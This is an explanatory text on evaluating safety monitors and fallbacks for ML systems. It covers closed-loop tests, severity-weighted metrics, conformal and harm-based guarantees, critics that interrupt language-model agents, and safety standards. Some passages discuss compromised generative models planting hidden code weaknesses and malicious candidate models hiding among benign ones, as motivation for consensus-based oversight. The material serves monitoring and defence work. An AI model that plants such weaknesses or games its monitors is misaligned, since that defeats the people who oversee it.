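A closed-loop test can give a very different result from a test that scores images one by one. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and automatic brakes. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian suddenly appeared from between parked cars, and the researchers added faults such as smoke, sun flare or noise to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared in an implausible way.

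The monitor caught about three quarters of the images with a detection error and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of all images. But when Guerin and colleagues counted accidents instead, the monitor prevented only half of them and reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%.

The difference in false alarms arose because one was enough to stop the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5% of images, the car would stop after an average of about 15 of the 220 images in a run. The accident figure is less certain, because only about eight runs had an accident without the monitor. It may also be too favourable, since the simulated brakes stopped the car instantly.

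Engineers should test the exact policy they plan to deploy, and repeat the test if they retrain it, because a different policy may run into different errors that the ensemble members share.

It helps to run every test twice from the same starting conditions. In the first run, the software records alarms but doesn't act on them, which shows whether the run ends in harm without intervention. In the second, alarms trigger the fallback.

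### Raise each hazard in steps

A stepped test increases one hazard at a time and records both harm and disagreement at every level. Here is how it would look for the invisible film, with the car travelling at 15 m/s and an obstacle 20 m ahead:

| True friction | Stopping distance | Speed at the obstacle | Spread of predicted distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 m | 0 | 0.2 m |
| 0.6 | 19.1 m | 0 | 0.2 m |
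| 0.5 | 22.9 m | 5.4 m/s | 0.2 m |
| 0.4 | 28.7 m | 8.2 m/s | 0.2 m |
| 0.3 | 38.2 m | 10.4 m/s | 0.2 m |

On a graph, impact speed would climb as friction fell below about 0.57, while the spread stayed flat and well below the 1 m threshold. The test is meant to find this range. No threshold on the spread could separate these crashes from the safe stops.

Dario and colleagues ran a similar test on the runway detector, using 2,212 images at three levels of each corruption. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. One monitor checked four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training images. The other compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections. Neither monitor is an ensemble, but the results show the same kind of gap:

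| Corruption | Images with an error | Alarms from image properties | Alarms from internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Frosted blur, level 1 | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Frosted blur, level 2 | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Frosted blur, level 3 | 41% | 72% | 19% |
| Random noise, level 1 | 32% | 100% | 15% |
| Random noise, level 2 | 60% | 100% | 18% |
| Random noise, level 3 | 82% | 100% | 13% |

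With frosted blur, the error rate nearly doubled between the clean images and level 2, but the image-property monitor raised no more alarms than it had on clean images. At level 3, it raised alarms on 72% of images. Engineers who tested only the strongest blur would have concluded that the monitor worked. Grewal and colleagues' driving ensemble also did worse in moderate weather than in extreme weather.

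As random noise increased, the network's errors rose from 32% to 82% of images, but the internal-feature monitor caught only 12% of them at level 1 and 6% at the other two levels. The image-property monitor rejected almost every noisy image, including the 68% at level 1 that the network had processed correctly. Rejecting those usable images is acceptable if noise is rare and the aircraft has another way to land.

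These tests used separate images, so they don't show how errors would build up during a landing. In a closed-loop version, engineers would repeat each level many times and plot the average harm per run. If the controller plans with a world model, they could also compare the real and predicted effects of different actions, as Vakalis did.

### Repeat the test on new kinds of hazard

A trigger can do well on the hazards its developers had in mind and still miss others, so engineers should keep some types of hazard out of development altogether. Holding back a few examples of a known type is not enough, because a trigger tuned on light fog will probably also handle slightly thicker fog.

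Dang and colleagues' design can do this with a short list of hazards. They treated each of nine threats in turn as the target and compared thresholds chosen with and without examples of that threat. A large gap between the two results means the trigger depends on knowing the danger in advance.

If engineers adjust the trigger after seeing how it performs on a held-out hazard, that hazard becomes part of development and they need a new one for the next test. It is therefore better to test on the held-out hazards only once the design is final.

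### What to measure

Suppose engineers complete 10,000 runs with the fallback switched off. Ninety runs end in a minor harm with a severity score of 1, and ten end in a severe harm with a score of 100. The trigger fires in time in all 90 minor cases and in none of the severe ones. It also fires in 495 of the 9,900 safe runs.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Harmful runs without a timely alarm, divided by all harmful runs | 10 / 100 = 10% |
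| Risk below threshold | Harmful runs without an alarm, divided by all runs without an alarm | 10 / 9,415 = 0.11% |
| False-alarm rate | Safe runs with an alarm, divided by all safe runs | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Residual harm | Average harm per run with the trigger and fallback in use | 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 |

The residual harm is calculated on the assumption that the fallback works perfectly after every alarm. Without the trigger, the average harm would be 1,090 / 10,000 = 0.109.

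The trigger has a recall, or detection rate, of 90%, but it prevents only 90 of the 1,090 units of harm (8%). Recall gives every harmful run the same weight, so it would also be 90% for a trigger that caught all the severe cases and missed ten minor ones, even though that trigger would prevent 99% of the harm.

The risk below threshold looks low partly because harm is rare in this example. If the trigger never fired, this risk would be 1%, the share of all runs that end in harm. Engineers should compare the two figures to see how much the trigger contributes.

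Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that account for severity. Safety Gain is how much the monitor improves safety, Residual Hazard is the danger that remains compared with a perfect model, and Availability Cost is how much useful work is lost. The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, which in the example is 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to compare monitors for a car's perception system.

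Warning time is the time between the first alarm and the harm, and it is only meaningful relative to the fallback. On the filmed road, an alarm 20 m from the obstacle comes too late for the fallback, so it counts as a miss.

Averaging the warning time over only the detected failures can favour a poor trigger. A trigger that catches one of ten failures very early and misses the rest gets an excellent average. *ReAP* (2026) avoids this by measuring the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and giving every missed failure a value of 1.

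The chance to prevent a failure can also pass early in a run. *RESCUE* continues failed runs many times from different checkpoints to estimate the last point at which an intervention could still help. With one robot policy, an alarm at a random moment would have come after that point in about 73% of the preventable failures. A late alarm is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is worse than others, but it still comes too late to prevent the failure.

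### Why a good ranking score can hide the same problem

AUROC, the ranking score from the earlier studies, also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose the 90 minor harms in the example above have higher disagreement scores than every safe run, and the ten severe harms have lower scores than every safe run. The AUROC would be 0.90, which most researchers would consider good. Weighting each failure by its severity would lower it to 90 / 1,090, or 0.08.

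No threshold would make this trigger useful. A threshold low enough to catch even one severe harm would also make the trigger fire in every safe run.

Dang and colleagues point out that a high AUROC doesn't ensure that engineers can find a good threshold, even when one exists. AUROC also doesn't measure how soon an alarm comes after a failure begins. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares two robot monitors whose AUROCs were too close to separate. At their chosen thresholds, one monitor's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, and the other's came 25 steps after.

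A score can also rank runs well for an irrelevant reason. All 262 failures in *RESCUE*'s data were runs that reached the limit of 220 steps. A score that tends to grow with run length could separate them from shorter successful runs without detecting anything wrong.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the trigger stays silent in $n$ independent runs and none of them ends in harm. If the true risk below threshold is $q$, the probability of this result is $(1-q)^n$. The largest risk that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

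$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Observing 300 harmless runs supports a claim that the risk is below 1%, and observing 30,000 supports a claim that it is below 0.01%. If one of $n$ runs ends in harm, the upper bound on the risk rises to about $4.7/n$. Even a risk of 0.01% may be too high, because with a severity of 5,000 the expected harm is 0.5 per run.

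The same formula applies to other events that never occur in a test. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports no false recovery attempts in 40 trials with a real robot. The true rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials.

The bound is valid only if the runs are independent and represent the conditions of use. Three hundred camera images from a single drive count as one run. Stepped tests don't count towards $n$, because the engineers choose the hazards instead of meeting them at their natural frequency. If the engineers change the threshold after seeing the results, they have to start counting again.

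A change in conditions also invalidates the bound. If 1 in 10,000 roads has an invisible film, 300 random runs have a 97% chance of including none. The claim that the risk is below 1% would be correct, because films are rare. But if the weather changed and 1 road in 10 had a film, the risk could be close to 10%, and the 300 runs would not have revealed this.

### Looking for rare harm in a simulator

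Thirty thousand real runs are often impractical, and engineers have to test collisions with people in simulation anyway. Simulators also let them make rare hazards more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose again that 1 road in 10,000 has a film. Engineers simulate 1,000 runs and put a film on half of the roads. This makes a film 5,000 times more common than in reality, so each filmed run gets a weight of 1/5,000. If the car crashes without an alarm in 400 of these 500 runs, the estimated probability per run is

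$$\frac{400}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.00008$$

or 0.008%. With films at their natural frequency, the engineers would need 12,500 runs on average to see one such crash.

This method requires engineers to know which hazard to make more common. Another method, splitting, estimates the probability of harm in stages. Engineers might keep the runs in which the car comes within 5 m of an obstacle, copy them with small random changes, and then keep the copies in which it comes within 2 m. If there are four stages, the last of which is a collision, and a tenth of the runs in each stage pass it, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 10,000. A few hundred runs per stage can be enough to estimate it.

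The test stages should depend on closeness to harm rather than on disagreement. The trigger misses failures in which disagreement stays low, so a search for high disagreement would lead away from them.

Both methods make sampling more efficient but can't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator has no films on its roads, the estimate for that hazard is zero no matter how many runs the engineers complete. If 1 real road in 1,000 has a film, the estimate above is too low by a factor of ten.

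If simulated images look slightly artificial, the ensemble members may disagree because of the graphics. The trigger may then fire before a simulated crash but miss the same crash on a real road. Engineers can check for this by reproducing some real, safe drives in the simulator and comparing the disagreement scores, which should be similar.

### Test the fallback too

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback works. In the real-robot trials in *RoboMonitor*, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures (83%), and the robot recovered from 13 of those, or 72% of all failures.

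A fallback can also ruin runs that would have gone well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language-model agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions such as searches. A second model, the critic, estimated the probability that the agent would fail. When that probability was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

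The critic's AUROC was 0.94 across three agents. But on a set of questions that required facts from several sources, none of the interventions improved any agent's success rate. One agent, MiniMax-M2.1, succeeded on 64% of the questions without interventions, and its success rate fell by 25 to 30 percentage points with them. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer. When interrupted, it tended to abandon that answer and try something else.

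Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that the three agents would have gained 4 to 8 percentage points if the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail.

They describe the effect of an intervention with three numbers. The failure rate without interventions is $p$, the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues is $r$, and the share of successful runs that it ruins is $d$. Then

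$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate $p$ is greater than $d/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the share of failing runs it rescues and $d$ is the share of successful runs it ruins. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these three rates from about 50 tasks, each run with and without interventions. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones. These rates put the threshold at 82%, slightly below the agent's failure rate, so they predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

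A pilot of this size can reveal a very harmful fallback but can't measure a small effect. Only about 5 of the 50 household tasks succeeded without interventions, so the estimate of 56% is based on very few cases.

The numbers for language-model agents don't carry over to robots. A robot that stops doesn't have to work out how to respond to a warning. But stopping has its own risks, and success rates leave out severity, so engineers should add up the harm instead. In the example with 10,000 runs, suppose the fallback prevents 72 of the 90 minor harms. In 5 of the 495 false alarms, it causes a new harm with a cost of 10, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking. The total harm is then

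$$\underbrace{1{,}000}_{\text{missed}} + \underbrace{18}_{\text{not prevented}} + \underbrace{50}_{\text{caused by the fallback}} = 1{,}068$$

compared with 1,090 without the trigger. A system with 90% recall and 5% false alarms would have reduced the harm by only 2%.

Guerin and colleagues found a real example of this drawback in software that chooses an emergency landing site for a drone. A monitor rejected sites that appeared to contain roads or buildings. It removed about 80% of the hazard measured across individual sites, but only about a third of the hazard measured at the drone's final landing site. When the monitor rejected a safe site, there was sometimes no other safe site to choose.

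To measure these drawbacks, engineers can start the fallback at random moments in safe runs. If the fallback is a human taking over, the test should use people who have been supervising for as long as they would in normal use and who don't know when the alarm will come.

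## What do calibration guarantees and safety standards establish?

Seo and colleagues set the threshold of their safety filter by conformal calibration, which mathematically guarantees a limit only on false alarms. Other methods limit harm itself, but they require records of harm.

### How conformal calibration works

Suppose engineers want a trigger to fire in at most 5% of successful runs. They record 99 successful runs and then:

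1. note the highest score in each run;
2. sort the 99 values from lowest to highest;
3. take the 95th value as the threshold;
4. fire the trigger in a new run as soon as the score exceeds this threshold.

If the new run is also successful and takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 runs. Only ranks 96 to 100 lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. For $n$ runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th lowest value, with

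$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{successful run}) \le \alpha$$

The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the same runs is equally probable. Independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable. A new run in a different season or with a different camera may not be exchangeable with the earlier runs.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. With 99 runs, the true rate for their threshold is usually between about 2% and 10%. With fewer than 19 runs, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no recorded score is high enough to guarantee 5%.

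This argument doesn't require the score to be related to danger. Suppose the software ignores the camera and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each run. A new number still has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the guarantee holds. But the trigger also fires in only 5% of failed runs, so it misses 95% of them.

Ensemble disagreement cannot detect an invisible film on the road, because the film does not change the disagreement scores. So a threshold that 5% of safe stops exceed would miss about 95% of the crashes.

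Engineers could instead calibrate on failed runs and choose a threshold that 95% of them exceed. This limits misses to 5%, as long as future failures resemble the recorded ones. With the random score, however, the trigger would also fire in 95% of successful runs.

### A trigger built from successful runs

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested how well such a trigger detects failures when engineers choose the score carefully. Their system, FAIL-Detect, monitors robot arms that copy human demonstrations. Both the score and the threshold come from successful behaviour alone, which helps because robots fail in too many ways for engineers to record them all.

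The threshold changes during a run. Xu and colleagues average the scores of one group of successful runs at each time step. They use a second group of successful runs to measure the furthest that each run's score rises above that average. Using the largest rise in each run makes the 5% limit on false alarms apply to the whole run. With a separate 5% limit at each of 100 steps, 99% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm if the steps were independent.

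They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and tested most of them on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They left out ensembles because ensembles require a lot of computation and an earlier study had found that one of the other scores worked better. The most consistent score measured how unusual the robot's observations were. For this score, a network learns to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution, and an observation that produces unusually large values counts as unfamiliar.

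Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, using the best score for each test. As with Lee and Har's method, 76% could mean missing 43% of failures and raising false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The averages are a little optimistic because an engineer would have to pick the score before knowing which one works best.

The guarantee was weaker on the real robots, where some thresholds relied on only 12 to 14 runs in the second group. With 12 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest value only limits the false alarm rate to 1 in 13, or about 8%.

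Changed conditions caused larger problems, though only on the real robots. In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved the camera up by 10 cm during the run, and thresholds from undisturbed runs still worked well. On the real robots, they either crumpled the towel beforehand and added an unfamiliar spatula, or swapped in a green towel. With thresholds from normal runs, most scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but engineers can do this only if they know the setting has changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky enough that they perhaps deserved an alarm.

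The study also found weaknesses in Sentinel's consistency score, which had caught 99% of failures on the box-closing task. The score took 1.45 seconds to compute at each step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the observation score. With its original fixed threshold, the average alarm on one task came at step 352, although successful runs took only about 151 steps. With a time-varying threshold, the average alarm came at step 119. Switching to the time-varying threshold improved accuracy in five of eight tests and reduced it in three, even though both kinds of threshold are designed to limit false alarms.

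### Limiting harm directly

To limit harm instead of false alarms, engineers need records of how much harm occurred. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that act through software tools, such as by changing a record or transferring money. For each proposed action, CASEL multiplies the estimated probability of an error by the estimated severity of its consequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Actions with a low product can go ahead directly. The others go to an automatic check, a trial in an isolated copy of the system, or a human.

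The threshold rule limits the average harm of the actions that go ahead directly. This is the risk below threshold from the previous section, weighted by severity. Engineers may use a threshold $\tau$ only if

$$\hat R(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\,n_\tau}} \le \epsilon$$

Here $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average harm among the $n_\tau$ recorded actions with scores up to $\tau$, $K$ is the number of thresholds considered, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on harm. The square root term allows for the chance that the sample average is lower than the true average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passes has a true average harm of at most $\epsilon$.

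A random score would pass this rule only if the system were already safe. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, an agent without checks caused an average harm of about 0.021 per action. A random score would select actions with the same average harm, so it would almost certainly fail a limit of 0.015.

The rule needs a lot of data. With 40,000 labelled actions, 20 thresholds and $\delta = 0.1$, the square-root term came to about 0.010. The policy's true average harm was 0.0048, but the rule could certify it only for limits of 0.015 or more. Halving the square-root term takes four times as many labelled actions. The formula is loose because it covers any pattern of harm between 0 and 1. For runs without harm, the $3/n$ bound is much tighter.

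The limit also has to suit the severity scale. An average of 0.015 would permit one error of the highest severity in every 67 direct actions.

The same simulation shows what happens when uncertainty alone decides which actions get a check. All four rules in the table used the same kinds of check and the same amount of computing:

| Basis for choosing which actions to check | Runs with a serious error | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a human |
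|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Severity | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability times severity | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL, which also weighs the cost of each check | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Ranking by probability of error led to the most harm, although it sent the fewest actions to a human. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works instead of measuring it, so the figures compare the rules under those assumptions and do not predict how the rules would perform in practice.

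### Betting on a need for help

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive limits on misses as well as false alarms. They use the complete record of each language-model agent run to label whether it needed an intervention. Software then searches for simple rules that fire often in the runs that needed an intervention and rarely in the others. For example, a rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and a tool reports an error.

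One firing is weak evidence, so the monitor accumulates it. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{\lambda}}$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it does not, $p_0$ is a reference firing rate for runs that need no help, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $e^\lambda = 4$, a firing multiplies the evidence by 3.08 and a silent step multiplies it by 0.77. If the software intervenes once the evidence reaches 20, three firings in a row are enough.

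When the rule fires at exactly the rate $p_0$, the multiplier averages 1, like the payout of a fair bet. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The limit on misses depends on how much more often the rule fires in runs that need help than in runs that don't. If the software finds no rule that separates the two groups, it returns a monitor that never intervenes.

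The guarantee has to account for the software learning its rules from a finite set of runs. Chen and colleagues use the same runs to learn the rules and to calibrate them, so they also need the result to be stable, meaning that it changes little when one training run is replaced with another.

In a test on programming tasks, the monitor stopped 13.6% of the runs that did not need stopping. It cut the text the model processed by 34%, and the share of correct outputs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. If that share refers to the runs left to finish, the monitor stopped only about 30% of the runs that would have failed. A monitor with these results is useful for saving money but would be poor at preventing injuries.

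The three guarantees differ in what they require of the data:

| Method | Recorded data | What the guarantee limits | Assumption about later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs | False alarms | Later successful runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| CASEL | Actions labelled with their harm, one from each run | Average harm of unchecked actions | Records are independent and have the same distribution as later actions |
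| Learn then Bet | Runs labelled by whether they needed help | False alarms and misses | Within each group, later runs are exchangeable with recorded ones, though runs may depend on each other |

CASEL takes only one action from each run because actions within a run affect each other.

Suppose engineers applied all three methods to the car, and then invisible films became a thousand times more common. CASEL's limit would no longer apply, because the same images would now lead to more harm. Learn then Bet's limit on misses would also fail, because most crashes would be of a kind that was rare in the recorded data. FAIL-Detect's limit on false alarms would still hold, because successful stops would look the same as before, but that limit does not cover crashes.

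### Taking safety from the safest models

Agreement between models can also be the basis of a guarantee. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider models that might produce outputs with hidden dangers, such as a planted weakness in computer code that no inspection would reveal. Their algorithm combines $k$ models, of which it assumes that $s$ are safe, without knowing which ones:

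1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rounds without an accepted output, give no answer.

Suppose there are five models and $s$ is 3. Two compromised models each give a dangerous output a probability of 0.5, and three safe ones give it 0.001. The average over all five is about 0.2, so a randomly chosen model would produce the output 20% of the time. The average of the three lowest is 0.001, so the algorithm accepts the output only 0.5% of the time. The chance of producing and accepting it in one round is therefore

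$$0.2006 \times \frac{0.001}{0.2006} = 0.001$$

The overall average cancels out, whatever the compromised models do. The average of the $s$ lowest probabilities can't exceed the average for any group of $s$ models, including the safest group. The risk over $R$ rounds is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. In this example, the risk over ten rounds is at most 1%.

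Engineers do not have to define or recognise a dangerous output to use the bound, but enough of the models must be safe for it to be useful. If all five models gave a dangerous output a probability of 0.9, the algorithm would accept it every time. The bound would still be true, but useless, because its limit on the risk would be above 100%. An ensemble whose members share an error has the same problem, since its safest members are no safer than the rest.

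Kalai and colleagues also point out that safe models' outputs need to overlap. Otherwise, the algorithm often gives no answer. Even harmless language models may overlap very little. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk can add up over repeated use. A moving car would need a safe fallback for when the algorithm gives no answer.

### Asking a human when the leading models differ

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitation learner that hands over to a human when its best models disagree. It considers many candidate models of how the human behaves and gives more weight to those that have predicted the human well. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the best models assigns to it, and asks the human with the remaining probability.

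Suppose one leading model gives braking a probability of 0.7 and steering 0.3, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The learner brakes with probability 0.7, steers with probability 0.1, and queries the human with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the two models gave identical probabilities, it would never query the human.

Under the method's assumptions, events that would be unlikely with the human in control stay unlikely with the learner in control, and requests for help become rarer over time. The guarantee compares the learner with the human, so it does not protect against a film that the human cannot see either.

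The most important assumption is that a correct model of the human is among the candidates and stays among the leading ones. The objection is that no realistic candidate is right about everything. One model might predict the driver well in fog, and another in snow. After a long snowy winter, the fog model could lose so much weight that it drops out of the leading group. The remaining models could then agree on the wrong action in fog, and the learner would not ask for help. The danger is greater if some candidates are malicious, because they could predict accurately until no benign model remained in the leading group to disagree with them.

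Cohen replies that the good model only has to avoid falling far behind the bad ones, not predict best at every moment. His result on keeping the true model in the leading group covers all time steps together. He considers the assumption realistic in theory for imitation, because a candidate has to describe only a human, not the computer running the learner. However, he does not think anyone could search all the necessary candidates in practice.

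This reply is sound if one of the candidate models is correct. If all of them are only approximately right, there may be no single best one, and the top-ranked model can keep changing indefinitely. A practical version would also need varied candidates. Training a hundred neural networks in the same way would take a hundred times as much compute and could produce similar models that share errors, as ordinary ensembles do. Cohen regards getting diverse models from neural networks as a hard but clearly defined problem.

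The human may also be unable to take over in time. Cohen argues that asking the human to take over makes things no worse, because if a person would crash after taking over at the last moment, a learner that copies such takeovers would crash too. But a driver who had been in control all along might have avoided the crash. Cohen accepts that the method might need changes before anyone uses it for heavy machinery.

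### What can a safety case claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) works out part of such an argument for an ensemble trigger. The main claim is that the risk of hitting an obstacle is sufficiently low. It is supported by narrower claims, each of which needs evidence. These claims cover the causes of error and the measures against them, and the trigger is one of several such measures.

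They tested it in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where agents had learned to reach a goal without hitting familiar obstacles. They then added one obstacle of an unfamiliar kind. They measured disagreement by how evenly the ensemble members' choices were spread over the four directions of movement.

Members also disagreed where two routes were equally good, which caused false alarms. To correct for this, Eilers and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, measured the disagreement again, and subtracted it. They adjusted the settings so that both versions had similar false-alarm rates:

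| Trigger | Average probability of an undetected hazard | Average probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | – |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement with correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Ordinary disagreement removed about nine tenths of the undetected hazards, and the correction removed about a third of the rest. If the safety case required a rate of undetected hazards below 0.3%, only the corrected version would meet it.

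These numbers support a narrow claim because the added hazard was always an unfamiliar obstacle, the kind of danger that disagreement detects best. The calculation also assumes that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm, and the correction requires the software to know which object is unfamiliar and what to replace it with. Eilers and colleagues leave open whether such evidence would be enough for certification.

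Their framework calls this kind of doubt a defeater, meaning a reason why part of the argument might be wrong. For example, the description of the operating environment or the list of causes might be incomplete, or the tests might omit rare situations. Engineers gain confidence in the argument by finding defeaters and ruling them out.

For the car with five friction models, conformal calibration could support a claim about false alarms on roads like those in the calibration data. Enough harm-labelled runs from normal use could support a limit on the average harm when the trigger has not fired. Neither would support a claim that the car is safe whenever the models agree, because the engineers have not ruled out one defeater, an invisible film on the road.

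### Requirements and advice in the road-vehicle standards

Car makers can structure such an argument with ISO 21448, a standard for vehicles that rely on complex sensors and software (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers dangers that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't detect a film. A different standard covers deliberate attacks on sensors.

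ISO 21448 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same two quantities that expected harm combines. None of its 34 defined terms refers to ensembles or uncertainty scores. Under its definitions, the film would be a triggering condition, and the friction models' inability to detect it would be a performance insufficiency.

One of the standard's examples shows why a second safety layer must not share the first layer's causes of failure. A driver-assistance system steers wrongly under one condition, and a camera meant to detect an inattentive driver fails under another. Harm can occur only if both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive. On the filmed road, by contrast, a single condition causes both the friction estimate and the disagreement trigger to fail.

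ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main clauses of ISO 21448 set objectives and list the documents the work should produce, while the four annexes are informative, meaning they contain advice. An earlier draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), put its section on machine learning in one of those annexes.

The main clauses are relevant to a silent trigger in three ways. Manufacturers specify in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable, for instance as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. They evaluate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios separately from the risk of known ones. They also keep monitoring for problems after release, under a clause ISO added in the 2022 edition.

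By the $3/n$ bound, it takes about 3 million accident-free kilometres of driving to support a target of at most one accident from unknown dangers per million kilometres.

A newer document on AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes general requirements, a section on metrics and threshold design, and examples of architectural measures. According to the trade publication All About Industries, no single metric or final test report is enough under this approach. Safeguards that operate while the car is driving count as one kind of evidence, alongside datasets, test results and monitoring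 in use.

Both documents are still current, although ISO has begun to revise the older one. According to ISO's project page, work on a working draft of the new edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* started on 3 July 2026. Its listed scope is the same as in 2022, so it is too early to know whether the new text will treat monitors differently. ISO has also listed the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have contained general requirements, as abandoned (status code 00.98) since 16 March 2026.

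### Monitoring after deployment

Engineers can check part of a calibration guarantee in the field by counting alarms in successful runs. If a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate triggers alarms in 15% of 1,000 successful runs, conditions have probably changed and the threshold needs recalibration.

A normal alarm rate is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in invisible films would not affect it. Field monitoring therefore has to record harm separately from the score, for instance through collision sensors, repair records and braking that was weaker than predicted. ISO lists monitoring incidents in the field as an example of work during operation.

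Crashes are rare, so it also helps to look for near misses. If engineers review only the runs with alarms, they will not find the dangers that the trigger missed. Suppose a fleet completes 95,000 runs without an alarm in a month, and 1% of them include a near miss. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would contain about ten near misses. Engineers could check whether those ten had a common cause and, if so, add it to the hazards for the next round of tests.
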